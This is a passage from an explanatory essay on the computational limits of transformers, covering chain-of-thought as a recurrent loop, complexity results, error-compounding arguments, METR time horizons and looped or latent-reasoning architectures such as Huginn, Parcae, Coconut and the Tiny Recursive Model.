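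The cup problem is the best candidate so far. Children can follow shuffled cups, at least when the cups move slowly, but a single pass through a fixed number of layers almost certainly cannot follow shuffles of every length.

### Finite people

All the limits in this section appear as inputs grow without end, and every physical device fails at some point as they do. A laptop has finite memory, so it cannot check nested brackets of every depth, and neither can a brain. If failing on long enough inputs ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it. On inputs of a particular length, a network can sometimes do better than a person. Few people would keep track of five cups through 300 shuffles without a slip, but a 24-layer network trained for the task does it with better than 90% accuracy if Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line is right.

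A critic can reply that some finite machines can be given more memory without changing their program. A laptop's owner, for example, can add memory and keep the same program for checking brackets. He and Wu make this distinction precise for a machine of their own design, whose memory consists of counters that wrap round like the hands of a clock. The size of the counters limits how long an input the machine can handle, and a separate learned part determines the rule it applies. After training on strings of at most five symbols and then being given larger counters, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. He and Wu built the memory by hand, so the machine had to learn only the rule. Their further claim that the brain's navigation system works this way is a conjecture. A plain transformer does not separate memory from rule in this way, because making it deeper means adding layers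 with new weights, and it has to learn what to do with them.

The reply has force against a single pass, but its comparison is not quite fair. A person following the cups remembers only one arrangement and updates it for as long as the shuffling goes on, so the number of serial steps grows with the time taken. The proper human counterpart of one forward pass is someone who sees the whole list for a moment and must answer at once. Nobody does well at that, and we don't usually regard it as a test of intelligence.

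## Whether generating text step by step lifts the limit

With a pencil, the same person can track the shuffled cups, though the work is tedious. She writes down the arrangement after each shuffle and uses her last line to work out the next one, continuing until she runs out of paper. A language model that writes a chain of thought works in much the same way, so the theorems about a single forward pass don't cover it.

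### A loop around a one-way network

Let $f$ be the whole network, which takes a text and returns the next token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write generation as

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

where the dot means that the new token goes on the end of the text. Inside $f$, signals run only forwards. From one step to the next, however, the formula works like that of a recurrent network whose state is the text so far, and Merrill and Sabharwal accordingly describe each written token as "a kind of recurrent state". A computer's processor has a similar structure. During one tick of its clock, signals pass one way through a fixed arrangement of gates. Registers then store the results and feed them back into the gates at the next tick.

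Generating text step by step removes the fixed limit on serial depth. Each pass needs the token that the previous pass produced, so an 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 80,000 layers in sequence, and it can write 10,000 tokens if the problem needs them. Training on finished texts stays parallel.

However, the loop passes little information at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of one token conveys at most about 17 bits, while an internal vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each has 64,000 bits. People disagreed about whether this was enough for real thinking even before chains of thought became common.

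### Byrnes on deliberation

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI and its safety, took up the question in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* in 2020, when GPT-3 was new. He said then that he had very low confidence in the post, and in 2023 he added a note that readers should not assume he still agreed with all or even most of it. His argument is still useful because it defends premise 2 unusually clearly.

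People often do better by thinking for longer. Someone looking at a picture of a camouflaged animal may see nothing for a minute and then suddenly spot it. Byrnes explains this as a search through combinations of mental models, which can continue for as long as necessary. He conjectured that a transformer learns to imitate such a search, with each layer doing roughly one step. The number of layers would then limit the search, and if the network imitates only the first 100 milliseconds or so of what a brain does, he wrote, it can never get further than that.

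A reader objected in the comments that GPT-3 sometimes reached the right answer when the prompt encouraged it to talk a problem through. Byrnes partly agreed, but he thought that writing out steps would not help with developing an idea, turning it into a unit and building on it, which have to happen in that order. If the model barely manages to develop the idea by its last layer and writes it down, it may spend 30 layers of the next pass recovering the idea from the text and have too few left to build anything. Another reader asked why the remaining 66 of GPT-3's 96 layers would not be enough. Byrnes agreed that more layers allow more steps but still expected a limit, since inventing a gadget might take 500 insights that depend on one another. He added that if the transformer had recurrence, "maybe all bets are off".

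His objection is partly right. The next pass can use an earlier idea by reading the written token or by consulting the cached internal vectors of earlier positions. The token enters at the bottom of the stack, so every layer can use it, but it conveys very little. The vectors contain far more but are useful only higher up the stack. An idea that does not fit into a few words therefore takes some layers to recover. The model must repeat this work on each pass, but the work need not grow with the number of passes. If recovering an idea takes 30 layers and extending it takes 20, a 96-layer model can do both on each of 500 passes as easily as on one, provided that it writes each insight in a form that 30 layers can take in. His argument might still describe what GPT-3 could do. To establish a limit on every transformer that writes, he would need to prove that no such form exists, and for anything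 an algorithm can do, the existing proofs indicate that one does.

### How much the written steps add

Pérez and colleagues gave the first of these proofs in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). They showed that a transformer that can generate text without limit is Turing complete, meaning that with suitable weights it can carry out any algorithm. Their construction uses hard attention and exact fractions of any length. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), lists a newer proof by Jiang and colleagues that instead uses ordinary softmax attention, with precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

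Unlimited generation is a generous assumption, so other theorists have asked what a transformer can compute in a given number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal answered this for several rates at which the number of steps grows with input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) answered it in terms of circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The table gives the results for an input of length $n$ and a fixed number of layers.

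| Written steps | What the model can solve | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Nothing outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, the class of a single pass | Logarithmic precision |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every yes-or-no question that an automaton can answer, including the cups | Logarithmic precision, attention that weights its chosen positions equally, slightly modified layer normalization |
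| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the class P | The same |
| $T$ | Anything that a circuit of $T$ "and", "or" and "not" gates can compute | Constant precision, vectors whose length grows with $\log n$ |
| Unlimited | Any algorithm | Those of Pérez and colleagues, or the milder ones of Jiang and colleagues |

The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. One of them is solving systems of linear equations, which is probably beyond a single pass.

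A logarithmic number of steps adds nothing because a shallow circuit can replace the serial steps with more gates. Suppose that a model writes only 0s and 1s and that $n = 1{,}024$, so it writes $\log_2 n = 10$ digits. There are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible chains. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one that the model would have written and read off its answer. With $n$ steps instead of $\log n$, there would be $2^{1{,}024}$ chains, which is too many to check this way.

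In the circuit result, the model evaluates the gates in order and writes each gate's output as a token. To evaluate a gate, it only has to look up the earlier outputs that feed into that gate and combine them, which takes a fixed number of layers however large the circuit is.

Simulating a general computer is harder because a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of one, can overwrite its tape, while a transformer can only add to its text. Each token in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction therefore records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, the network adds up all the moves so far to get that position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

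Attention computes averages and not sums, so the network has place 3 at step 12 as the pair $(3/12, 1/12)$ and the same place at step 20 as $(3/20, 1/20)$. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalization to cancel the denominators. From a pair $(x, y)$ the network forms $(x, y, -x, -y)$ and scales it to length one. Both pairs then become

$$\frac{(3, 1, -3, -1)}{\sqrt{20}}$$

and the product of two such vectors is 1 if the places are the same and smaller if they differ. The difference can be tiny. For places 300 and 301 the product falls short of 1 by about $6 \times 10^{-11}$, less than a 32-bit number can register. The construction is correct under its conditions, since the precision grows with the text, but nobody should imagine that a chatbot computes this way.

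Merrill and Sabharwal also proved an upper limit on the benefit. Up to logarithmic factors, an ordinary machine can reproduce $t$ written steps on an input of length $n$ in about $t^2 + n^2$ steps of its own. The added power therefore grows with the number of written steps, and a short chain of thought adds little on a long problem.

### The cups, written down

A model can solve the cup problem by writing down the order of the cups after each shuffle. If the cups start as ABCDE and the first three shuffles are "swap the first and second", "swap the second and third" and "move the last cup to the front", the model writes BACDE, then BCADE, then EBCAD. Each line depends only on the line before and the next shuffle, so the model can look it up in a table of 14,400 entries (120 arrangements by 120 shuffles). A few layers are enough for this, whether the list has ten shuffles or ten thousand.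 Without these written steps, the best known construction needs about four more layers every time the list doubles.

Li and colleagues tested this by training transformers with and without a chain of thought on large amounts of synthetic data for four tasks: composing permutations, modular addition, repeatedly squaring a number, and working out the output of a given circuit. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for parity, its simplest case. The other three tasks are probably hard to do in parallel. On these, networks without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed altogether, while networks with one succeeded once they had more than some small number of layers.

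These were small networks trained on one task at a time with the correct steps supplied. Li and colleagues also mention that worked examples in a prompt can improve a large language model's reasoning even when the steps in the examples are wrong. They take this as a sign that the form of a chain of thought matters at least as much as its content. That fits the theory, in which the gain comes from having more serial steps, but it also suggests that the written text may not describe the computation that produces the answer.

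### What a finite context window takes back

Turing completeness requires unlimited text, but real models have a limited context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example, which at 17 bits per token is about half a megabyte. A model with no other memory has a finite, though enormous, number of states, so the exact equivalence with P no longer holds. A laptop also has a finite number of states, which is one reason to be careful about using "not Turing complete" as a criticism.

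The half-megabyte still matters in practice. If every shuffle takes one token and every written arrangement takes five, the window is full after about 43,000 shuffles. The model doesn't need most of that text, since only the latest arrangement matters, so software that deletes old lines and supplies the shuffles in batches could keep it going indefinitely. For tasks that need more information at hand than the window holds, the software would have to store it in files. The model then serves as the Turing machine's finite controller and the disk as its tape.

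### A bound on each response

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that none of this helps. They estimate that a model with vectors of length $d$ performs about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations to process a prompt of $N$ tokens, whatever the task. They report that a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems cannot be solved in less than a given amount of time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task that needs $n^3$ steps or more, where $n$ is smaller than $N$, the model or any agent built on it "will unavoidably hallucinate". They add that one agent cannot check another's work on such tasks.

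The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 is sound, but it limits a response only if the computation in the response is limited. "Hallucination Stations" reports a measurement of about 6.4 billion operations per token, and a model performs roughly the same number for each token it generates. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore adds about 64 trillion operations to those for the prompt. The paper's bound depends only on the length of the prompt, but the output can grow longer as the task gets harder.

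Sikka and Sikka's examples also support the claim less than they seem to. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, but a prompt that states the problem has to contain $2n^2$ numbers. The prompt length $N$ is therefore at least $2n^2$ and $N^2$ at least $4n^4$, so the available computation exceeds what the task needs even before the model writes anything. Another example is listing every string of $k$ tokens over an alphabet of $n$. With two symbols and $k = 10$, the list has 10,240 symbols, and a model that writes it out runs a separate pass for each one. With $k = 20$, it has 21 million symbols, which no current context window could hold and which would take a person eight months to write at one symbol per second. Sikka and Sikka also claim that a model cannot say how many such strings there are, although the answer is $n^k$.

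Sikka and Sikka anticipate the appeal to reasoning models and doubt it for two reasons. First, the basic operation in such a model is no more powerful than before, and a single step of the reasoning may itself be too hard for it. The results on written steps answer this objection, because they break the computation into steps that are each easy. Second, the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is correct, but it is a resource limit that applies to any device that has to write out an exponentially long answer. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which they cite as a case where reasoning models collapse, takes more than a million moves with 20 disks. Length would not explain failures on small versions of the puzzle, though.

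A model can also use tools to get around the limit. Sikka and Sikka's hardest example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, which by brute force means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes. A known method that builds up the best partial routes takes about 400 million steps, and a model can write it as a short program for a laptop to run. An opinion piece in Financial Express objects that this moves the problem, because the transformer still has to decide when to delegate, and a model that cannot recognise its limits "may not know when to reach for the calculator." That can happen, but recognising that a question involves a large multiplication is much easier than doing the multiplication, and a model that always uses code for arithmetic doesn't need to know its own limits. The harness can also run tests automatically. How well models delegate depends on their training,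 and the argument from complexity is irrelevant to it. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can do more than one, so their theorem has little bearing on the systems that companies sell as agents.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun's objection accepts that the loop can run for a long time and expects it to go wrong. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off the path to a correct one. The chance that $n$ tokens contain no such error is

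$$(1 - e)^n$$

and it falls exponentially. With $e = 0.001$ and $n = 10{,}000$ it is about 0.005%, or one answer in 22,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that $e$ is the same everywhere, that errors strike independently and that no error can be put right. The last assumption does most of the work. Imagine instead that a model that has gone off the path finds its way back with probability $r$ at each token. In the long run it is on the path a fraction

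$$\frac{r}{e + r}$$

of the time, however long the text. With the same $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.01$, which means that a mistake survives for about 100 tokens on average, the figure is 91%. This is a toy model too. Later text can overrule a wrong line in a proof, since a model can write "that is wrong" and start again, but no later text will unsend an email. Still, a modest ability to repair errors is enough to turn certain failure into usual success.

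The best evidence about $e$ and $r$ comes from long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents attempt them in a harness with tools. METR describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Completing such a task requires noticing mistakes, though not necessarily the agent's own. METR also observes that agents often write code in one go where a person would need several attempts, so part of their success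 comes from making few errors rather than from repairing them.

GPT-5's failures seem to depend mainly on which tasks it can do, and much less on how many tokens it has to get through without a slip. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. If its failures had been random slips, accumulating at a constant rate, it would have had a 40% to 63% chance of succeeding on each task of between 90 minutes and three hours. METR normally runs each task six times, and at those odds all six runs would agree on fewer than 7% of these tasks. But GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third.

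The formula is more plausible if we redefine $e$ as the rate of errors that the model never repairs, but it then no longer implies a ceiling. Success falls to one half after about $0.69/e$ tokens, so halving $e$ doubles the length of task a model can manage. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the human time, the growth from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours would mean that $e$ had fallen about two-hundredfold. The formula gives no reason why $e$ cannot keep falling, which LeCun's argument would need.

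### How far to trust the time horizons

METR warns that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works by itself, and that the human times come from people with little prior context, like new employees. It calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it used for these models, so the figure for Mythos Preview shows little more than that its horizon is long. It also warns that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

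The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. As a result, the early growth in time horizons from GPT-4 onward overstates how much the models improved.

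METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

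The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month. He argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that real research work is far messier than the benchmarks and that models can handle only much shorter stretches of it. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

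LeCun's argument may have more force in this kind of work. An agent can learn from a failing test that it has made a mistake, so $r$ is high where a computer can check the work. A poor choice of research question produces no error message, and an agent may build on it for days. If so, the harder errors are to notice, the more they compound. People have the same trouble, but they have colleagues and years of seeing which of their choices turned out badly.

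### What the loop leaves over

Written reasoning removes the computing limit that a fixed number of layers imposes, at least up to the size of the window, but it takes a lot of computation. To update one arrangement of the cups, the small Llama model would perform 6.4 billion operations on each token, while a conventional program would do one table look-up. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably intractable in practice. For an input of $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, $n^2$ steps are a million passes and $n^3$ are a billion. At a plausible speed of 100 tokens per second, a million passes would take almost three hours and a billion about four months. Byrnes similarly objected to making a network simulate a serial computer to run an algorithm that was originally parallel. He guessed, again with low confidence, that this might waste a millionfold.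 A commenter replied that a model that can write on a page can also write commands for a computer, which is roughly how agents now avoid most of the extra computation.

The model also has to learn what to write, and the theorems do not guarantee that training will find the right weights. He and Wu point out that proofs of universality keep the unbounded part of the computation in a numerical precision or in an address, such as a position in the text, and that trained networks fail on this kind of quantity at lengths they did not see in training. To follow the cups, a model that has written 4,999 lines has to find the 5,000th shuffle, and if it trained on at most 1,000 shuffles, that training does not determine how it will do so. Large models get much of their reasoning skill from reinforcement learning, which works best where software can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.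 Newsroom America reports that the method works less well when results are vague or slow to appear, as when a researcher decides what to investigate next. The strengths and weaknesses that METR found fit this account of training at least as well as they fit any account of the architecture.

It is now less clear how much current models depend on the written loop. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks with text and tools, while models of about the same period managed roughly three-minute tasks without a chain of thought. The two tests used different tasks, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. GPT-6 Astra has narrowed it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, estimates the model's horizon without written reasoning at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the test has few tasks that are too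 hard for the model. The same team's earlier median forecast was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. The gains were especially large on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as following a chain of look-ups. This would be expected if Astra does some of its serial work in hidden vectors, as reports of its looped layers suggest.

Whether a transformer that rereads its own output still counts as feed-forward depends on whether the term describes the network or the whole system. The network is feed-forward and can reason at length when it runs repeatedly, so in that sense the claim that a feed-forward design cannot do so is false. If the term describes the whole system, the loop disqualifies it, and the claim may be true but does not apply to any chatbot. A critic could say that adding the loop gives up the original idea, but the decoder in the 2017 paper already produced its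 output one token at a time, reading back what it had written. What changed afterwards was mainly that people let it write more before it had to answer.

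## Running the same layers more than once

A model that reasons in writing has to turn each step into a token before it can build on it, and a token carries very little information. The model could keep far more by sending its internal vectors back through the same layers. Looped transformers do this by running a block of layers several times within one forward pass, so their serial depth is greater than the number of layers they store.

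### One pass with a loop in it

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two entry layers first turn the tokens into vectors $e$, one for each position. The loop starts from random vectors $h_0$ and runs the same four layers, written $R$, over and over:

$$h_{t+1} = R(h_t, e)$$

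After the last round, two exit layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With 32 rounds, a vector passes through $2 + 32 \times 4 + 2 = 132$ layers, although the model stores only eight. Each round processes all positions at the same time, so training remains parallel.

A much older procedure works in a similar way. The square root of 2 can be found by starting with any positive number $x$ and repeatedly replacing it with $(x + 2/x)/2$. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Every round applies the same rule and uses the 2 again. A rule that used only $x$ would give the same result for the square roots of 2 and 3 from the same starting number. For the same reason, the formula above feeds $e$ into every round and not just the first.

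The square-root calculation can stop when two successive values agree to the desired number of digits, and a looped transformer can use a similar rule. Geiping and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities after successive rounds and stopped the loop when they hardly differed. On exam questions, the model ran on average 3.5 rounds longer for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Stopping early leaves gaps in the cache, because a later token may run for more rounds than an earlier one and need keys and values that were never computed for the earlier token. The model then uses the earlier token's keys and values from its last completed round. This works because every round computes them with the same matrices.

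Looping over the same layers takes less memory for weights than using separate layers, but it doesn't reduce the computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 model that runs a stack of 22 blocks twice. It needs about as much computation as a model with 44 separate blocks. It also needs as much memory for cached keys and values, because the second run produces different ones. Its developers tried sharing the cache between the two runs, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

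### From the Universal Transformer to Huginn

Dehghani and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, a year after the original transformer, with the Universal Transformer, which applied a single block repeatedly. After each round, a small trained function computed a halting probability for every position. A position stopped when its probabilities added up to more than a threshold or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

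Interest in such designs revived in 2025, when two of them, Huginn and ByteDance's Ouro, reached billions of parameters. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro runs its entire stack of 48 blocks four times, without separate entry or exit layers. It has a learned gate for deciding when to stop, but Raschka points out that the released code computes all four rounds anyway.

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens and varied the number of rounds at random, so the model would learn to work with different amounts of computation. Two attempts failed before this one succeeded. In the first, the loop mixed the positions together until the model predicted the same vector for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous round, and 32 rounds were no better than one.

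The successful model depends heavily on its loop. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, it scored 35% with one round, compared with 25% for guessing. As the number of rounds increased, its score rose to 49%, 65%, 69.5% and 69.9%. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren, it scored 0% with one round and 35% with the most rounds tested (42% under more lenient marking).

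Extra rounds eventually stop helping, but they help for longer when the prompt gives the model more to work with. On a harder set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 rounds with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a second model with the same layers that ran the shared block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, it scored 1.8% on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 9%. The extra computation helped, but the single-pass model did far less computation, so the comparison does not show that looping was the best way to use it. By the team's estimate, training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. Its scores were roughly comparable to those of OLMo-7B, an ordinary open model of the previous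 generation. The newer OLMo-2, also with 7 billion parameters, scored 62% on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning. However, it had five times as much training data as Huginn, and Geiping and colleagues had tested their data mixture very little.

### Keeping the loop from exploding

The failed runs are typical of looped models, and Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, worked out one cause. If one leaves out the attention and feed-forward parts, what remains of a round is

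$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e$$

where $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices. If $A$ stretches some direction by a factor of 1.1, then 32 rounds stretch it 21-fold and 100 rounds almost 14,000-fold. Prairie and colleagues found that $A$ had grown to a factor of 1 or more in the runs that broke down and had stayed below 1 in those that worked.

To fix this, Parcae makes $A$ a list of factors, one per coordinate, each of the form $\exp(-\Delta \exp(a))$, where $a$ and the positive step size $\Delta$ are learned. Each factor lies between 0 and 1 whatever value training gives $a$. An ordinary looped model trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates (which set how large training's adjustments are), while Parcae trained successfully at all five. At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae did better than an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data, and reached up to 87.5% of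 the quality of a transformer twice as large.

Even when the model is stable, extra rounds eventually help less. In a version with about 140 million parameters, the error in predicting text fell from 3.28 with one round to 2.97 with four, but only to 2.95 with eight. Prairie and colleagues describe the curve as an exponential decay towards a floor.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, turn this flattening into a design principle. If the rounds are heading for a fixed point, where another round would change nothing, a solver can look for that point directly. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes a vector $y_0$, and a smaller shared network $T$ refines it until

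$$y^* = T(y^*, y_0)$$

holds approximately. The number of rounds then varies with the input, up to a maximum, and the memory needed for training does not grow with it. A model of this kind with 770 million parameters did better than a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that had trained on twice as many tokens.

As training went on, the proposal $y_0$ moved closer to the fixed point. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that they could eventually remove the solver from the trained model with little loss. If that holds widely, some of the benefit of looping comes from using it during training, and a network that makes only one pass when in use can keep that benefit.

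### A loop against separate layers

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a block of $k$ layers run $L$ times does nearly as well as $kL$ separate layers on synthetic reasoning problems such as addition. On many reasoning tests for language models, the looped model was competitive with the one with separate layers, and sometimes better, despite having a fraction of the weights.

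The answer is less favourable for predicting text in general. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token and differed in how many of these were repeats. Their formula counts a block of $N$ parameters that runs $r$ times as

$$r^{\varphi} N$$

ordinary parameters. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if it were 0, repetition would be useless. They measured 0.46. Take a model with two entry layers, two exit layers and a block of four layers that runs four times. It stores 8 layers and pays for 20, but is worth $4 + 4^{0.46} \times 4$, or between 11 and 12. At a larger scale, a looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million but cost as much to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

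The value of $\varphi$ depends on the design and the training. It fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues saved memory by training only on the last few rounds, as Huginn's developers had done, and rose to 0.65 when they added parallel connections between rounds. A September 2026 study of a design called SMELT, which Raschka summarises, found a net gain. SMELT runs the middle half of its layers twice and offsets the extra computation by making the vectors narrower. It then restores the lost parameters by adding experts, which are alternative feed-forward parts of which each token uses only a few. On the study's fitted curves, SMELT needs about 7% to 18% less training computation than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters to reach the same error. The two results are compatible because repeating a layer adds depth without adding parameters, and this gives a net gain if the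 designer can restore the parameters with little extra computation.

Averages over all text also don't show differences between kinds of task. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a 28-layer transformer, a transformer with 112 separate layers, and a looped model that stores 28 layers but runs 112. The looped model has 8 entry layers, 12 layers that run eight times, and 8 exit layers. Scores are percentages, and the last column shows how much of the gap between the two models without loops is closed by looping.

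| Test | 28 layers | 28 layers with a loop | 112 layers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |

The loop almost makes up for the missing layers when the model has to reason about figures in the question, but it helps little when the answer is a fact the model must have stored. This makes sense, because running a layer again adds computation without adding room for facts. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment with the same pattern, in which looping improved results on mathematical problems with several steps but barely changed the amount of memorised information. Looping might still help a model use facts it has already stored, by returning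 it to layers that Biran and colleagues' models seemed to have passed too soon.

### Learning one step and repeating it

A network that runs one block many times may learn step-by-step procedures more easily, since it has to learn the step only once. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inside the Loop* with a puzzle in which 16 numbered points form a ring. The prompt lists the links between neighbouring points in random order, and the model has to give the end point of a walk of up to 15 links from a given start. They compared a four-layer block run eight times with a network of 32 separate layers, which had eight times as many parameters.

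At the learning rate that suited the looped model, it solved the puzzle in all five training runs, while the 32-layer network failed in all five. At about a third of that rate, the 32-layer network succeeded in four runs out of five, so its earlier failure was partly due to the learning rate. The looped model still learned over a wider range of conditions. Neither did well on a ring of 32 points, where going the other way round cannot shorten the walks. One of three looped models learned to follow six links, and no 32-layer network got beyond the first.

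The two kinds of network also solved the puzzle differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from the internal vectors which point of the walk the network had reached. In the looped model, the intermediate points appeared one after another over successive rounds. In the 32-layer network, the classifiers found only the starting point for the first 25 layers, then all the points of a four-link walk between layers 26 and 30. The team also replaced the looped model's vectors midway with those from a walk that began elsewhere, and the results confirmed that the model used the intermediate points to reach its answer.

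Looped models may not all reason in such neat steps. Sesodia and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues that looked for such a chain in Huginn and found little evidence of one.

### Reasoning without words

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can simulate $T$ steps of written reasoning with $T$ rounds. In principle, the written steps would then be unnecessary, and several groups have tried to do without them.

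The best-known attempt is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), by Hao and colleagues. Suppose a model has to work out 3 × 17 + 4. With a written chain of thought, it would write "3 × 17 = 51" token by token and read this back. With Coconut, it takes the vector that comes out of the last layer and feeds it into the first layer as the next input, in place of a token's vector. After a fixed number of these steps, it returns to ordinary text and writes 55. Training starts from examples with written reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors in stages, until only the final answer is left to check.

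Coconut's recurrence runs from one position to the next, whereas Huginn's runs in depth. Coconut also avoids the loss of information that worried Byrnes, since the model doesn't have to compress an idea into a few words and then recover it from them. But its passes still have to happen one after another, as they do in written reasoning.

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that small models do about as well with such hidden reasoning as with written reasoning. Above a billion parameters, however, earlier hidden-reasoning methods fell behind on mathematics, and the gap grew with model size. The researchers think this is partly because each token of a written chain has a correct answer to learn from, while the hidden vectors lack such guidance and can drift away from any meaningful calculation.

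A method called LOTUS puts a row of blank slots between the question and the answer and runs the whole model over them several times, refining all the slots at once. In training, each slot has to match a particular token of a correct written solution, so LOTUS still learns its hidden steps from written ones. On GSM8K, a model with 3 billion parameters scored within one point of the same model using written reasoning. It did better on average on other kinds of mathematics tests, and its reasoning was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. This is good evidence that hidden reasoning can match written reasoning on short problems. But the number of slots is fixed, with enough room for school mathematics, so the result is little evidence about proofs that take thousands of steps.

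Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, report a similar tie in programming. Their looped 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.6% on four tests, compared with 63.2% for a version that reasoned in writing. But a version trained to give only the answer scored 62.7%, so written reasoning added only half a point on these tests and was easy to match. More rounds did not reliably help. In a simpler version of the model, the average peaked at 63.2% with three rounds and fell to 61.7% with eight.

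### Two tiny networks and some very hard Sudokus

Looping has had its most striking successes in networks thousands of times smaller than a chatbot. Wang and colleagues' 2025 Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. It learned from about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, and solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, and 40% of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzles. A few months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network of at most 7 million parameters, solved 87% of Sudoku-Extreme and 45% of ARC-AGI-1. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad then got 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme with an Attractor Model of 27 million parameters.

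On the same Sudokus, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 all scored 0%. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The three models date from early 2025 and answered in text without special training on Sudoku, while the small networks were trained only on Sudoku. A puzzle also counts as solved only if every cell is right. And a general model that can run code could solve any Sudoku more easily with a short program.

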